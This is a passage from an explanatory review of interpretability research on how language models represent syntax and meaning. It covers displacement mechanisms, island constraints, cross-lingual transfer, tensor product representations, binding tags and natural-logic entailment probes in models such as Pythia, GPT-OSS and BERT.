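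Directions from sentences with one clause transferred unevenly to sentences with two, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". They worked well up to "nurse" and poorly from "said" until "liked", where they worked better again. The early success is unsurprising, because the model reads from left to right and the two kinds of sentence don't differ before "said". In most grammars, both kinds contain the same dependency, and the extra clause only makes it longer.

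### The same heads in every construction

Distributed alignment search can find effective directions even in untrained networks, so evidence from other methods matters. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, studied the same seven constructions by transplanting the outputs of whole components, which requires no training. In Pythia 1B, the same three attention heads, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9 (counting from zero), stood out in all seven constructions. They carry information from the displaced phrase to the verb, and later feed-forward steps use it to predict the next word. The same heads stood out in 20 sentences from real text. The larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had mechanisms shared across constructions.

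Amplifying the three heads improved or maintained Pythia 1B's accuracy on most types of minimal pairs involving gaps, including some with long-distance dependencies. It also helped with subject-verb agreement when another noun came between the subject and the verb. The heads may therefore carry grammatical relations in general, not just displacement.

Kumon and Yanaka also compared the two methods directly. With new vocabulary and a different sentence template, transplanting found the same heads, but directions trained by distributed alignment search no longer worked well. This weakens the evidence from the original transfer experiment but not its main conclusion. The two experiments also test slightly different things. Kumon and Yanaka transplanted outputs between sentences of the same construction, which showed that the same set of heads is responsible in each construction. A head could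 still send a different signal for clefts than for questions. Only transfer from one construction to another tests whether the signals are interchangeable.

In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) test for shared representations in a third way, by training a model briefly on one altered example and measuring which other predictions change. If two constructions share a representation, a change to one should spread to the other. They applied this test to Pythia 1.4B with the same filler-gap constructions, but avoided what they describe as confusions between specific tokens in the earlier experiment. In their tests of word endings, word senses and syntax, changes spread to linguistically related examples in trained models but not in untrained ones.

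Kumon and Yanaka got different results for the words "any" and "ever". These words need a suitable context, so "No student has liked any" is a natural way to begin a sentence but "The student has liked any" is not. Questions, "if" clauses, superlatives and "only" can also provide such a context. According to an influential theory from 1979, all these contexts allow the words because of a single property of their entailments. But in Pythia 1B the important components varied between the eight contexts tested, with no sign of a shared mechanism. Linguists have also moved away from the single-property theory, partly because it doesn't cover questions. The result is therefore evidence against one linguistic analysis, but might fit another that treats the contexts separately.

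### A constraint that depends on the words

Some structures, which linguists call islands, block displacement of the phrases inside them. In 1967 the linguist John Ross proposed that a phrase can't move out of just one half of a coordination, which explains why "I know what he hates art and loves" sounds wrong. Yet "I know what he looked down and saw" sounds fine, although the object of "saw" has also moved out of one half.

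Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, studied this contrast in 25 models from five families, with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. They adapted 33 sentence patterns from Fergus and colleagues, who had collected acceptability ratings from 442 people on a scale from 1 to 7. For each pattern, they measured how much more strongly the model expected a gap after "what" than after "that". If *S* is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability, the score is

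[S(no gap | what) − S(no gap | that)] − [S(gap | what) − S(gap | that)].

A high score means that "what" makes an object after the verb less likely and a gap more likely. The scores correlated with the human ratings at between 0.54 and 0.80, depending on the model. These are some of the clearest cases at each end, which the researchers selected partly because people and models agreed on them:

| Words after "I know what she" | Human rating | GPT-2 | Pythia 410M | Qwen2 0.5B |
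|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 | 5.68 | 4.90 |
| ran out and got | 5.89 | 2.99 | 5.48 | 4.69 |
| sat back and enjoyed | 5.00 | 5.99 | 4.28 | 3.80 |
| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| baked cookies and won | 2.16 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| ate candy and developed | 2.11 | −0.76 | 0.19 | 1.34 |

Boguraev and Mahowald tested whether coordinations use the ordinary mechanism in the three small models in the table. They trained directions on simple sentences such as "I saw what she got" and applied them to sentences like "I saw what she went back and got". The directions worked better the more strongly a model predicted a gap in the coordination. The researchers conclude that coordinations use the ordinary mechanism, and that it is blocked to varying degrees.

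The successful transfer to acceptable coordinations is good evidence of sharing, but the correlation is partly built into the measure. In "baked cookies and won", the model predicts an object after both "what" and "that", so even transplanting a whole hidden state between the two sentences would barely change the prediction. Transplanting the entire final state in either direction shifts the log odds by exactly the amount the formula above gives. Weak transfer in these sentences would therefore be likely whatever mechanism the model used.

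The researchers next looked for the block itself. They took eight clearly acceptable and eight clearly unacceptable coordinations, and trained directions that make the model treat an unacceptable one as acceptable. These directions also worked on coordinations held out from training. When the researchers placed all 33 patterns along them, the order closely matched how strongly the models predicted a gap, including for patterns of intermediate acceptability.

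In GPT-2, the directions already had a strong effect just after the first verb, before the second verb had appeared, so the first half of the coordination evidently matters a great deal. It also provides a shortcut, because a simple classifier could separate the 16 coordinations perfectly using only old-fashioned word vectors for the first verb phrase, with no information about sentence structure. Acceptable examples tend to begin with light verbs such as "went" and "looked", and unacceptable ones with a verb and its own object. Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge that the directions may track something like this difference.

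They then used one of these directions to look for a linguistic explanation. They ran GPT-2 on 100,000 short passages from old books and measured where the word in the position of "and" fell along the direction. Near the acceptable end were phrases such as "crept up and stolen" and "look up and see", along with some uses of "to" and "for". Near the other end were "meat and bread", "books and papers", "or" and "nor". They suggest that GPT-2 distinguishes an "and" that links the steps of a single event from a purely logical "and", like the overlap of sets in Montague's "walks and sings".

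Linguists have made similar proposals. Ross himself derived "went to the store and bought" from "went to the store to buy", and Andrew Kehler argued in 2002 that displacement is possible if one event leads naturally to the next or causes it. But the ratings don't fit this neatly, because "ate candy and developed" was among the worst for human readers even though it presumably describes a cause and its effect. The examples from books also differ in a simpler way, since "and" mostly joins verbs at one end and nouns at the other. As the researchers say, the two uses of "and" are a hypothesis about the mechanism that still has to be tested.

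### From one language to another

If a model has an abstract mechanism for displacement, it might use it in more than one language. In August 2026, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested this with four models of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters: mGPT, Tiny Aya and two versions of Llama 3.2. They covered 15 languages, though not every language in every test, and three phenomena:

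- **Number agreement**, as in "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are".
- **The gender of a pronoun**, as in "Mary lied because she".
- **Displaced objects**, as in "I know what she saw".

They trained a direction in one language and used it to swap values between two sentences in another language. For example, a direction for number trained on English might change the prediction in an Italian sentence from "è" ("is") to "sono" ("are"). Transfer was significantly stronger than in controls that used unrelated words as answers, or that applied a direction for one phenomenon to another. It was usually weaker than when they trained and tested a direction in the same language.

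Transfer also weakened as the grammatical distance between two languages grew, at all nine positions tested (three for each phenomenon). Language families explained less, and for displaced objects, transfer within a family was not significantly stronger than transfer between languages in general.

In mGPT, some languages acted as hubs, meaning that directions transferred well both to and from them. Their grammar tended to resemble that of many other languages in the sample. The correlation between a language's hub score and its average similarity to the others was 0.59 for number, 0.85 for gender and 0.75 for displacement. The amount of training text in a language predicted hub scores less well, although its correlation for gender was still 0.72. Each correlation is based on only 7 to 13 languages, so none is very reliable.

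The test sentences in different languages were close translations of each other, so the directions might only connect translated words, such as "is" and "è". To check this, the researchers replaced the expected answers with new ones for number and displacement, and transfer remained broadly above the controls. They couldn't do this for gender. The gender test is also weaker evidence about syntax because "Mary lied because he" can begin a grammatical sentence if "he" refers to someone else.

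### Categorical rules and graded mechanisms

Textbook rules of syntax usually either apply or don't. For example, an object has either moved or stayed in place, and Ross's constraint treats all coordinations alike. Transfer inside these models, however, varies with the construction, the language, the number of clauses and whether the moved phrase refers to a person.

Partial transfer doesn't by itself show that a mechanism is graded. A network could store a yes-or-no variable for displacement, and a direction fitted on a few hundred sentences might capture it imperfectly, with better results on sentences that resemble the training examples. The scores would also vary continuously because they are based on probabilities.

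The island experiment comes closer to showing a graded mechanism, because coordinations of intermediate acceptability fell between the extremes along the learned direction. But Boguraev and Mahowald compared average positions, each over 100 sentences. A pattern such as "sat back and enjoyed" could have an intermediate average because every sentence lies in the middle, or because some sentences lie at one end and the rest at the other. The second result would suggest that the model classifies each sentence categorically, with different results for different sentences of the same pattern. The individual positions would help to distinguish these two explanations.

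A categorical rule could also produce graded predictions if the model assigns some probability to each of several uses of a word. Suppose one use of "and" always permits displacement and the other never does. A model that gave each use a 50% chance in a particular sentence would predict a gap with intermediate probability, even though the rule for each use is categorical. Boguraev and Mahowald prefer to treat the difference between the uses as a matter of degree. Human ratings are also graded, so graded predictions don't by themselves show that a model differs from speakers.

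These models are small, and the largest in any of the intervention experiments has 12 billion parameters. At this size, there is fairly good evidence of shared mechanisms for displacement, because the results from transplanted heads, trained directions and brief retraining all support this. There is much weaker evidence of a mechanism that, like Function Application, works the same way regardless of which words it operates on.

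Even a perfectly categorical signal for displacement would provide only part of the information composition requires. A single direction holds one number at each position. At "liked", this number can indicate that the verb's object came earlier, and perhaps whether it was a person, but it cannot distinguish "the boy" from every other possible object. To compute what "It was the boy that the man liked" means, the network also has to retrieve "the boy" and represent the boy as the one who was liked and the man as the one who liked him.

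## How one vector can hold a structure of roles and fillers

"The dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. The dog is the agent (the one that acts) in the first and the patient (the one acted on) in the second. Agent and patient are roles, and the items that occupy them, such as "dog", are fillers. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the task of recording which filler goes with which role. A hidden state is a list of numbers, so it isn't obvious how it could record this.

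### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks offer no real alternative to theories on which the mind manipulates symbols. Their argument has three premises:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that the dog chases the cat can also think that the cat chases the dog.
2. Systematicity requires representations with constituents. In a symbolic system, both thoughts contain the same symbols in different arrangements, so a system that can build one can also build the other.
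3. A network either has such representations or lacks them. If it lacks them, it could learn one thought without the other, and any systematicity it showed would be an accident of its training. If it has them, it merely implements a symbolic system, and calling it a network only describes the hardware.

The first premise seems safe for simple sentences like these. The third is weaker, because it assumes that a network with constituents would be a symbolic system in every way that matters. A network might represent constituents only approximately, or in a form that affects what it can learn and which mistakes it makes. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, observe that some replies to the argument propose a specific way for vectors to preserve relations. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed a prominent one, the tensor product representation.

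### Tensor products

Suppose that dog = (1, 0), cat = (0, 1), agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out. Adding the fillers gives (1, 1) for both sentences. Smolensky instead multiplies each filler by its role before adding. The tensor product of a filler **f** and a role **r**, written **f** ⊗ **r**, is a matrix with a row for each number in **f** and a column for each number in **r**. Each cell contains the product of the two numbers. The vector for "dog chases cat" is then replaced by the matrix dog ⊗ agent + cat ⊗ patient:

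| Sentence | Sum of the fillers | Sum of the fillers times their roles |
|---|---|---|
| dog chases cat | (1, 1) | top row (1, 0), bottom row (0, 1) |
| cat chases dog | (1, 1) | top row (0, 1), bottom row (1, 0) |

The two matrices differ, and multiplying either one by the agent vector recovers its agent. The first gives (1, 0), which is dog, and the second gives (0, 1), which is cat. Researchers call this step unbinding.

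This recovers the filler exactly because the two role vectors are at right angles. If patient were (0.6, 0.8) instead, the matrix for "dog chases cat" would have top row (1, 0) and bottom row (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by the agent vector would then give (1, 0.6), which is dog plus 0.6 times cat. The interference from cat arises because the role vectors overlap, and its size is their dot product, 0.6.

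We can avoid this interference by multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead, which has a dot product of 1 with agent and 0 with patient, so it recovers exactly (1, 0). Zhang and McCoy (2026) explain in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that such a vector exists for every role if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Three role vectors with two numbers each can't be linearly independent, so a network with more roles than dimensions for them will have some interference.

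A hidden state is a vector of fixed length, not a matrix. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore use a variant that converts the matrix into a vector of the required length:

h = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

For any one role, this means multiplying the filler by a matrix specific to that role. Our sentence becomes A₁dog + A₂cat + b, where A₁ is the matrix for the agent and A₂ the matrix for the patient, so such a sum can preserve who did what. The ridge regression that Nagar and colleagues fitted to compounds such as "bookstore" has the same form, with one matrix for each position.

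A transformer could produce such a sum without computing any tensor products. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that attention similarly multiplies states by learned matrices and adds the results. If one head attended to the subject and another to the object, their outputs would be A₁dog and A₂cat.

But like ridge regression, the formula has no term that depends on two fillers together. A tensor product can therefore record which word stands where, as a syntax tree does, but the network would need further steps to compute a denotation for "fake gun".

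In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin raised a different objection. They argued that the vector for "dog" can't cause anything when it is part of a sum of tensor products, because it isn't physically present in the sum the way the word "dog" is present in the written sentence "the dog chases the cat". Experiments can test whether the parts of such a sum affect what a network does.

### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

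In 2019, McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky introduced a method for finding tensor products in trained networks and applied it to recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. In 2020, Soulos and others applied the method to a recurrent network that had learned the SCAN commands. They also edited individual role-filler pairs inside the network, and its output changed accordingly.

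McCoy and colleagues extended this work to large language models in August 2026. Their method, DISCOVER, starts with a hypothesis about the roles in the input. It then fits the formula above to the network's vectors by adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b. Finally, the researchers replace the network's vectors with the formula's and check whether the rest of the network still produces the right output.

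They first trained ten copies of a recurrent network to reverse lists of up to six letters. In Q M Z C, M could have the role "second", "third from the end", or a combination of the two. With the combined roles, the network produced the right list at least 99.98% of the time in every copy. Roles counted from the end did nearly as well, while roles counted from the start did poorly, which makes sense because the network has to output the last letter first. Giving every letter the same role, which amounts to adding up the fillers, also failed.

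They repeated the test with four types of network and three tasks: copying, reversing, and taking letters alternately from the two ends. The combined roles averaged above 99% accuracy in eleven of the twelve pairings of network and task, and 97.3% in the other. The number of roles alone doesn't explain these results, because defining each letter's role by its neighbours always worked less well, even though it creates 729 roles and the combined scheme only 21.

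### Lists and sentences in language models

In a decoder-only model, the full stop is the first position that can hold information about the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues studied the states at full stops in seven models with up to 27 billion parameters, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b. For each model and several of its layers, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from this state alone. A reconstruction counted as correct only if every word was right. Accuracy was 100% for sentences like "The spy helped the poet", and usually above 85% for lists of three to five nouns and above 50% for sentences with more varied structures.

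They then gave the decoder the vectors DISCOVER had produced. For the simple sentences, the roles subject, verb and object worked perfectly. For the lists, positions counted from both ends worked about as well as the model's own states.

The more varied sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", make it possible to tell grammatical roles from positions. One set of roles gave each word's path to the main verb in a syntax tree, and another gave only its place in the sentence. The positional roles worked much better, even when the researchers trained decoders to produce a syntax tree instead of the original sentence. The state at the full stop therefore seems to resemble an ordered list of words more than a tree, although a decoder can produce the tree from the list.

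The formula's vectors were often easier to decode than the model's own. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reconstructed 96% of the varied sentences from the formula's vectors and 71% from the model's vectors. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's vectors contain a noisy version of a symbolic structure, which the formula reproduces without the noise.

That may be right, since the decoder had learned only from real states. But DISCOVER receives the correct words and positions as input, so it can put back a word that the model's state has partly lost. A successful replacement shows that the formula contains enough information for the decoder, but not that the real state contained all of it.

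### GPT-OSS on six tasks

Experiments with a separate decoder can't show what the language model itself uses. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced states inside GPT-OSS while it worked on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three grammatical tasks (rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions). They replaced the states in all 25 layers at every input position where the text varied between prompts. GPT-OSS then generated its answer from the replacements.

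The most successful hypothesis was that each state contains a role-filler pair for its own token and for every earlier token of the variable input. The roles depended on the task, and one was "subject noun, as represented at the adjective that modifies the object". With these roles, GPT-OSS came close to its normal accuracy on every task. The largest average loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Positional roles did only slightly worse on the grammatical tasks, so these scores alone don't establish that the model uses grammatical roles for those tasks.

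A derivation of "7 + −6 * 3" first computes −18 and then −11. In the arithmetic experiment, the roles include each number's place and sign and the operators seen so far, but not the other numbers. The replacement states therefore contain no term that depends on both 6 and 3, yet GPT-OSS gave nearly as many right answers with them as it usually does. It must be able to do the multiplication after it has read the input, when it begins to generate its answer. The unmodified model might still compute −18 earlier, but it doesn't seem to need to.

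### Editing a single role or filler

If the network uses the parts of a tensor product, changing one part should have a predictable effect. To change the third letter of Q M Z to U, the researchers subtract the formula's vector for "Z in third place" from the network's own state and add the vector for "U in third place". They call this edit constituent surgery, and it generally changes every number in the state by a small, specific amount.

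In GPT-OSS, an edit usually has to cover many positions and layers, because the hypothesis says that later tokens also hold information about the edited word. The researchers tested 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each. These are some of the results they highlight:

| Edit | Share of outputs that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Change a number, e.g. 3 to 8 in "−2 + 3 * −4" | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
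| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

The average over all 31 kinds was 90.3%. Most of the highlighted results are higher than this, so some of the others must have been considerably lower.

Moving an adjective also changes its position in the sentence, so the edits might change only word order. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In both, moving "popular" to just before "librarian" shifts it from fifth place to eighth, but it then modifies the object in the first sentence and a noun inside a phrase describing the object in the second.

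If the edits depended only on word order, an edit made for one kind of sentence should also work on the other. Edits succeeded 94–100% of the time on the kind they were made for. On the other kind, they succeeded at most 7% of the time for sentences with prepositional phrases, but up to 61% of the time for sentences with relative clauses. The model clearly uses grammatical roles, though the edits for relative clauses may also depend on word order.

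These results answer Fodor and McLaughlin's objection fairly well, at least for GPT-OSS. Replacing the vector for a role-filler pair changes the output as changing the sentence would, even though that vector isn't separate from the rest of the state.

The results also suggest that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mainly at that word and spreads information about the word's role over other tokens. When the researchers edited only the states at the word itself, changing a filler worked almost as well as before, but changing a role worked much less well.

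### Does the structure extend to new pairs?

A network could pass many of these tests without combining roles and fillers. It might have learned unrelated vectors for "dog as agent" and "dog as patient". DISCOVER can imitate such a network because, with enough dimensions, it can also learn a separate vector for every role-filler pair.

McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs when they trained DISCOVER. For example, the training data might include "doctor" as an object but never as a subject. If the language model builds both pairs from a shared vector for "doctor", DISCOVER should be able to predict the missing one. If the pairs are unrelated, DISCOVER could do no better on *n* new pairs than assign the *n* leftover words to the *n* empty positions at random, which succeeds with probability 1/*n*!.

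DISCOVER did much better than this on the states at full stops, and on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. It often needed a penalty during training for using more dimensions than necessary. In tuning tests on three of the language models, accuracy with five new pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86–90% with it. The penalty gives DISCOVER no information about the withheld pairs, so it doesn't seem to create the result. In the corresponding arithmetic test, accuracy with two new pairs was 43% even with the penalty, below the 50% expected from the random strategy.

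Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about whether a system that can represent one combination must be able to represent the other. DISCOVER shows that GPT-OSS represents the two combinations in a related way. But the model had presumably read about doctors as both subjects and objects, so this doesn't show that it could have handled one combination without having learned it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks could therefore have compositional representations and still fail tests like COGS, where "hedgehog" appears in a new grammatical position.

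Word2vec, an early system that learned a fixed vector for each word, illustrates this. In word2vec, king − man + woman is close to queen. But if "queen" had been missing from the training text, nothing would have moved its vector there.

The networks also learn structure only when the task requires it. In networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, which makes the original order irrelevant, the sum of the filler vectors approximated the networks' vectors reasonably well. Fodor and Pylyshyn could therefore still argue that a network's systematicity depends on its training, while a symbolic system's doesn't. But that objection concerns why a network has constituents, and these experiments are strong evidence that a trained network can have them.

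McCoy and colleagues think that networks only approximate symbolic systems, a position Smolensky calls limitivism. They cite the GPT-OSS interventions, which succeeded 90.3% of the time on average and would always succeed in a true symbolic system. This is weak evidence, because the failures could also come from slightly wrong hypotheses about the roles or from GPT-OSS's ordinary errors, since it gets only 76% of the syllogisms right even without any intervention.

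### The linear representation hypothesis

Many researchers who study the inside of language models assume the linear representation hypothesis, that a hidden state is a sum of vectors for separate concepts, possibly with different weights. If the concepts are "dog", "chase" and "cat", the sum doesn't show which animal chases which, just as when word vectors are added. Making "dog as agent" a concept of its own avoids this, but 50,000 words and 100 roles would then require 5 million such concepts. A tensor product representation needs only 50,100 vectors and the map W.

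The two hypotheses are compatible, because a tensor product representation is also a sum of vectors, one for each role-filler pair. The tensor product hypothesis adds a claim about how those vectors are related. Zhang and McCoy argue that this claim explains why several common methods work. For instance, if two sentences differ only in their subject, subtracting one state from the other cancels all the other terms, so the difference should be the same whatever the verb and object are. A linear probe for the subject should work because unbinding is linear.

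They fitted the formula to sentences like "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. The formula accounted for more than 90% of the variance in three text-embedding models, but only somewhat over 60% in the states of three language models at the full stop. They then used the formula to construct probes without separate training, and these largely matched the accuracy of trained probes. They could also use it to predict the effects of transplanting a state from one sentence into another, which can make a model complete "the student will be seen by the" with "linguist" instead of "actor". The correlation between the effects of real transplants and those constructed from the formula was above 0.999 in all three language models.

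This correlation, though impressive, is weak evidence of binding. The experiments used only 82 fillers and 3 roles, with 128 numbers in each filler vector and 4 in each role vector. Vectors of that size let the formula learn an unrelated vector for every filler-role pair, and a table of unrelated vectors could presumably predict the transplants just as well. The evidence that the pairs share components comes mainly from tests with withheld pairs, which Zhang and McCoy ran only as an exploratory experiment.

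Their results show that when a linear probe fails to identify an item, the network may still encode it. In some small recurrent networks, probes had difficulty identifying the item at certain positions, yet the formula could replace the networks' states with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Tags that connect several tokens

A model can also represent a structure by connecting the states at different tokens, instead of putting the whole structure into one vector. If a text describes "a green square and a blue circle", the model has to represent which colour belongs to which shape. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models add a kind of tag, which they call a binding ID vector, to the states of an entity and its attribute. "Green" and "square" share one tag, and "blue" and "circle" share another. The model can then find the square's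 colour by matching the tags.

Wattenberg and Viégas describe this as a match between parts of two states. If *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the states and the matrix A extracts the tag, the tokens belong together when A*t*₁ ≈ A*t*₂. The tag resembles a database ID, which connects two records without describing either.

Feng and Steinhardt used interventions to show that the tags affect the model's answers. They found the tags in every sufficiently large model from the Pythia and LLaMA families. The tags vary continuously, and the model distinguishes two tags less reliably when they are closer together.

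Later work found that such a system isn't enough for longer lists. In a text like "Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam, Tim loves tea", a model could find who loves jam by storing that jam was in the second pair. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that this positional mechanism works well for pairs near the beginning and end of the text but is unreliable in the middle. Models supplement it with a lexical mechanism, which uses the word "jam" to find its partner, and a reflexive one, which points directly to "Bob". The paper found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on ten tasks.

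In a semantic derivation, a clause's position in the list would make no difference. The models usually reach the same answer, but they do so partly by tracking positions, and how much they rely on each mechanism varies across the text.

### What a list of features can miss

Many interpretability researchers look for features, which are directions in a model's hidden states that correspond to recognisable concepts. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few features in a large set. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that such methods can mislead if the model also represents relations.

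Suppose a state has the form **x** + A**y**, where **x** describes the agent and **y** the patient. If **v** is the feature for "dog", the method will probably find two features, **v** and A**v**. Both mean "dog", but **v** appears when the dog is the agent and A**v** when it is the patient. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. A researcher who doesn't know about A might treat them as unrelated.

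Echo features can also undermine attempts to change a model's behaviour. Suppose each state contains information about the current token and, in a different format, about the previous one. A probe for toxic language could succeed by reading only the previous token's information. But the model's next word might depend mostly on the current token, so removing the direction the probe found might have little effect.

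Some features may be too rare to find. If a model combines features by multiplication, 1,000 features could produce a million ordered pairs, many of which would hardly ever occur in the data. Binding tags would be difficult to find because they wouldn't correspond to any concept. The same tag could connect "green" to "square" in one text and "Bob" to "jam" in the next.

Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural. Zhang and McCoy have since provided some support for echo features. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on their simple sentences and looked for a separate feature for each combination of word and role, such as "actor as subject". They scored how reliably such a feature was more active when the combination was present than when it was absent. The scores ranged from 73% to 98% across the six models, compared with 50% expected by chance. However, they had chosen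 these combinations as the correct answers in advance, and the sentences varied in almost nothing else.

Wattenberg and Viégas propose a stronger test. If a single linear transformation could turn many features into their apparent duplicates, this would be good evidence that the duplicates come from a shared relation. For roles, the transformation that turns "dog as agent" into "dog as patient" should also work for "cat", "doctor" and nouns that the researcher didn't use to find it.

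## Entailment, negation and reference inside the network

A network that represents which noun is the agent and which is the patient has only part of a sentence's meaning in Montague's sense. To have the rest, it must also compute what the sentence entails and what the situation is like if the sentence is true. Researchers have looked for both in hidden states.

### Replacing "dog" with "animal"

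"A dog barked" entails "an animal barked", but "no dog barked" doesn't entail "no animal barked". With "no", the entailment runs the other way, from "no animal barked" to "no dog barked". "A dog barked" is true if the set of dogs and the set of barkers overlap, and they still overlap if we replace the dogs with the larger set of animals. "No dog barked" is true if the two sets don't overlap. In that case a subset of the dogs, such as the poodles, can't overlap with the barkers either, but a larger set, such as the animals, might.

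Natural logic is a family of inference systems that work directly on sentences, without translating them into formulas. They determine, for each position in a sentence, whether replacing the word there with a more general or a more specific one keeps the sentence true. "Every" allows a more specific noun and a more general predicate, so "every dog barks" entails both "every poodle barks" and "every dog makes a noise".

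Geiger, Richardson and Potts treated a small part of natural logic as a hypothesis about hidden states in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020). They wrote 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one noun, such as "The three children are not holding plants" and the same sentence with "flowers". An algorithm can decide whether the first sentence entails the second by finding the relation between the two nouns and reversing it if the sentences contain "not". The relation between the nouns is the algorithm's only intermediate result.

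After training on a large collection of ordinary inference questions, BERT got 94.4% of the pairs without "not" right, but only 2.2% of those with "not". There were just two possible answers, so it must have been answering almost as if "not" were absent. The training data contained only 38 examples with negation in both sentences, but adding another collection with about 18,000 such examples hardly helped. After training on some of the new negated pairs, BERT got 90.0% of the remaining ones right, although their nouns hadn't appeared in the negated training pairs.

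To find out whether BERT used the relation between the nouns, Geiger and colleagues transplanted hidden states between examples. Suppose one example goes from "not … trees" to "not … elms" and another goes from "pugs" to "dogs" without negation. The answer to both is "entailment", but the noun relations are opposite. Moving a state from the second example into the first should change the answer if the state holds the noun relation, but not if it holds the final answer. Two negated examples couldn't separate these possibilities, because the answer would always be the opposite of the noun relation in both.

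The researchers tried 36 locations, then ran about 7 million swaps at the most promising one, the third-layer state at the changed noun in the second sentence. They looked for groups of examples in which every swap had the predicted effect, and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be below 10⁻⁸.

The match is therefore not a coincidence, but the largest group contains less than 4% of the examples and only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns. The search could have missed larger groups, and BERT may use other locations for other words. The result is evidence that BERT uses the algorithm for a small part of its vocabulary.

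### Several quantifiers in one sentence

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to much harder sentences. In one example, "Not every sad baker fairly admits not every odd idea" entails "Some baker does not admit no idea". The natural logic algorithm compares matching phrases from the bottom of the tree upward. It relates "odd idea" to "idea", then the larger phrases that contain them, and finally the whole sentences, producing an intermediate result for each pair.

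The training data contained the smallest set of examples from which a simple symbolic program could learn to answer all the others. BERT got 88.5% of the test questions right, compared with 46.3% for a recurrent network and 80.2% for a network that the researchers built around the dataset's tree.

They then swapped states among 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly, testing one pair of phrases at a time. For almost every pair, they found a substantial group of examples on which BERT behaved as the algorithm predicts. The groups for the recurrent network were much smaller. In BERT, the best match for the relation between the two object phrases was in the fourth layer, at the position of the first sentence's adjective. The researchers could decode this relation with probes at nearly every location they tried, but swaps worked at only a few, so most of the locations that contained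 the information apparently didn't affect the answer.

This is closer to a semantic derivation than the experiment with "not" was, but the training may have encouraged BERT to form these intermediate results. The researchers trained the networks to predict the relation between each pair of matching phrases as well as between the sentences. Testing one pair at a time also can't show that BERT uses the result for the objects to compute the result for the verb phrases, and then uses that to compute the result for the sentences.

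The third limitation is that a network could learn which replacements each quantifier allows without representing the function on sets that semanticists take the quantifier to denote. For example, "no dog barked" and "at most two dogs barked" both remain true if we replace "dog" with "poodle", but only the second is true if exactly one dog barked. Knowing that both sentences allow this replacement is therefore not enough to distinguish their meanings.

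Both studies used a version of BERT, a small model from 2018, that the researchers had trained for the task. The experiments by McCoy and colleagues suggest that a newer model, GPT-OSS, can work out syllogisms after reading the premises, but they don't show how it handles "no" or "every" in the process.

### Sentences as updates

Inference can also depend on a whole text. If a chest in a story contains only a key and you pick up the key, the chest is now empty, although no sentence says so. Dynamic semantics accounts for this by treating the meaning of a sentence as an update to a record of what is known so far. This record, called an information state, can be defined as the set of situations compatible with the text.

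Suppose the only open questions are whether the chest contains a key and whether it contains an apple, which gives four possible situations. "There is a key in the chest" leaves two of them, one with the apple and one without, so the statement that the chest contains an apple is still neither true nor false. "The only thing in the chest is a key" leaves only the situation with a key and no apple, so that statement is false, even though the sentence doesn't mention apples. "You pick up the key" then replaces this situation with one in which the chest is empty. The meaning of each sentence is a function that takes an information state and returns a new one.

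Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for information states in BART and T5, two transformers from 2019. They trained the models to continue two kinds of text. Alchemy texts list the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to pour, drain or mix them. TextWorld texts come from games in which a player explores rooms and moves objects. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict whether statements such as "the second beaker has 2 green" were true at the end of a text. In TextWorld, a statement could also be undetermined.

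The table shows the percentages of entities (or pairs of entities) and of complete situations for which the probe got every statement right.

| Method | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, situations | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on an untrained transformer | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
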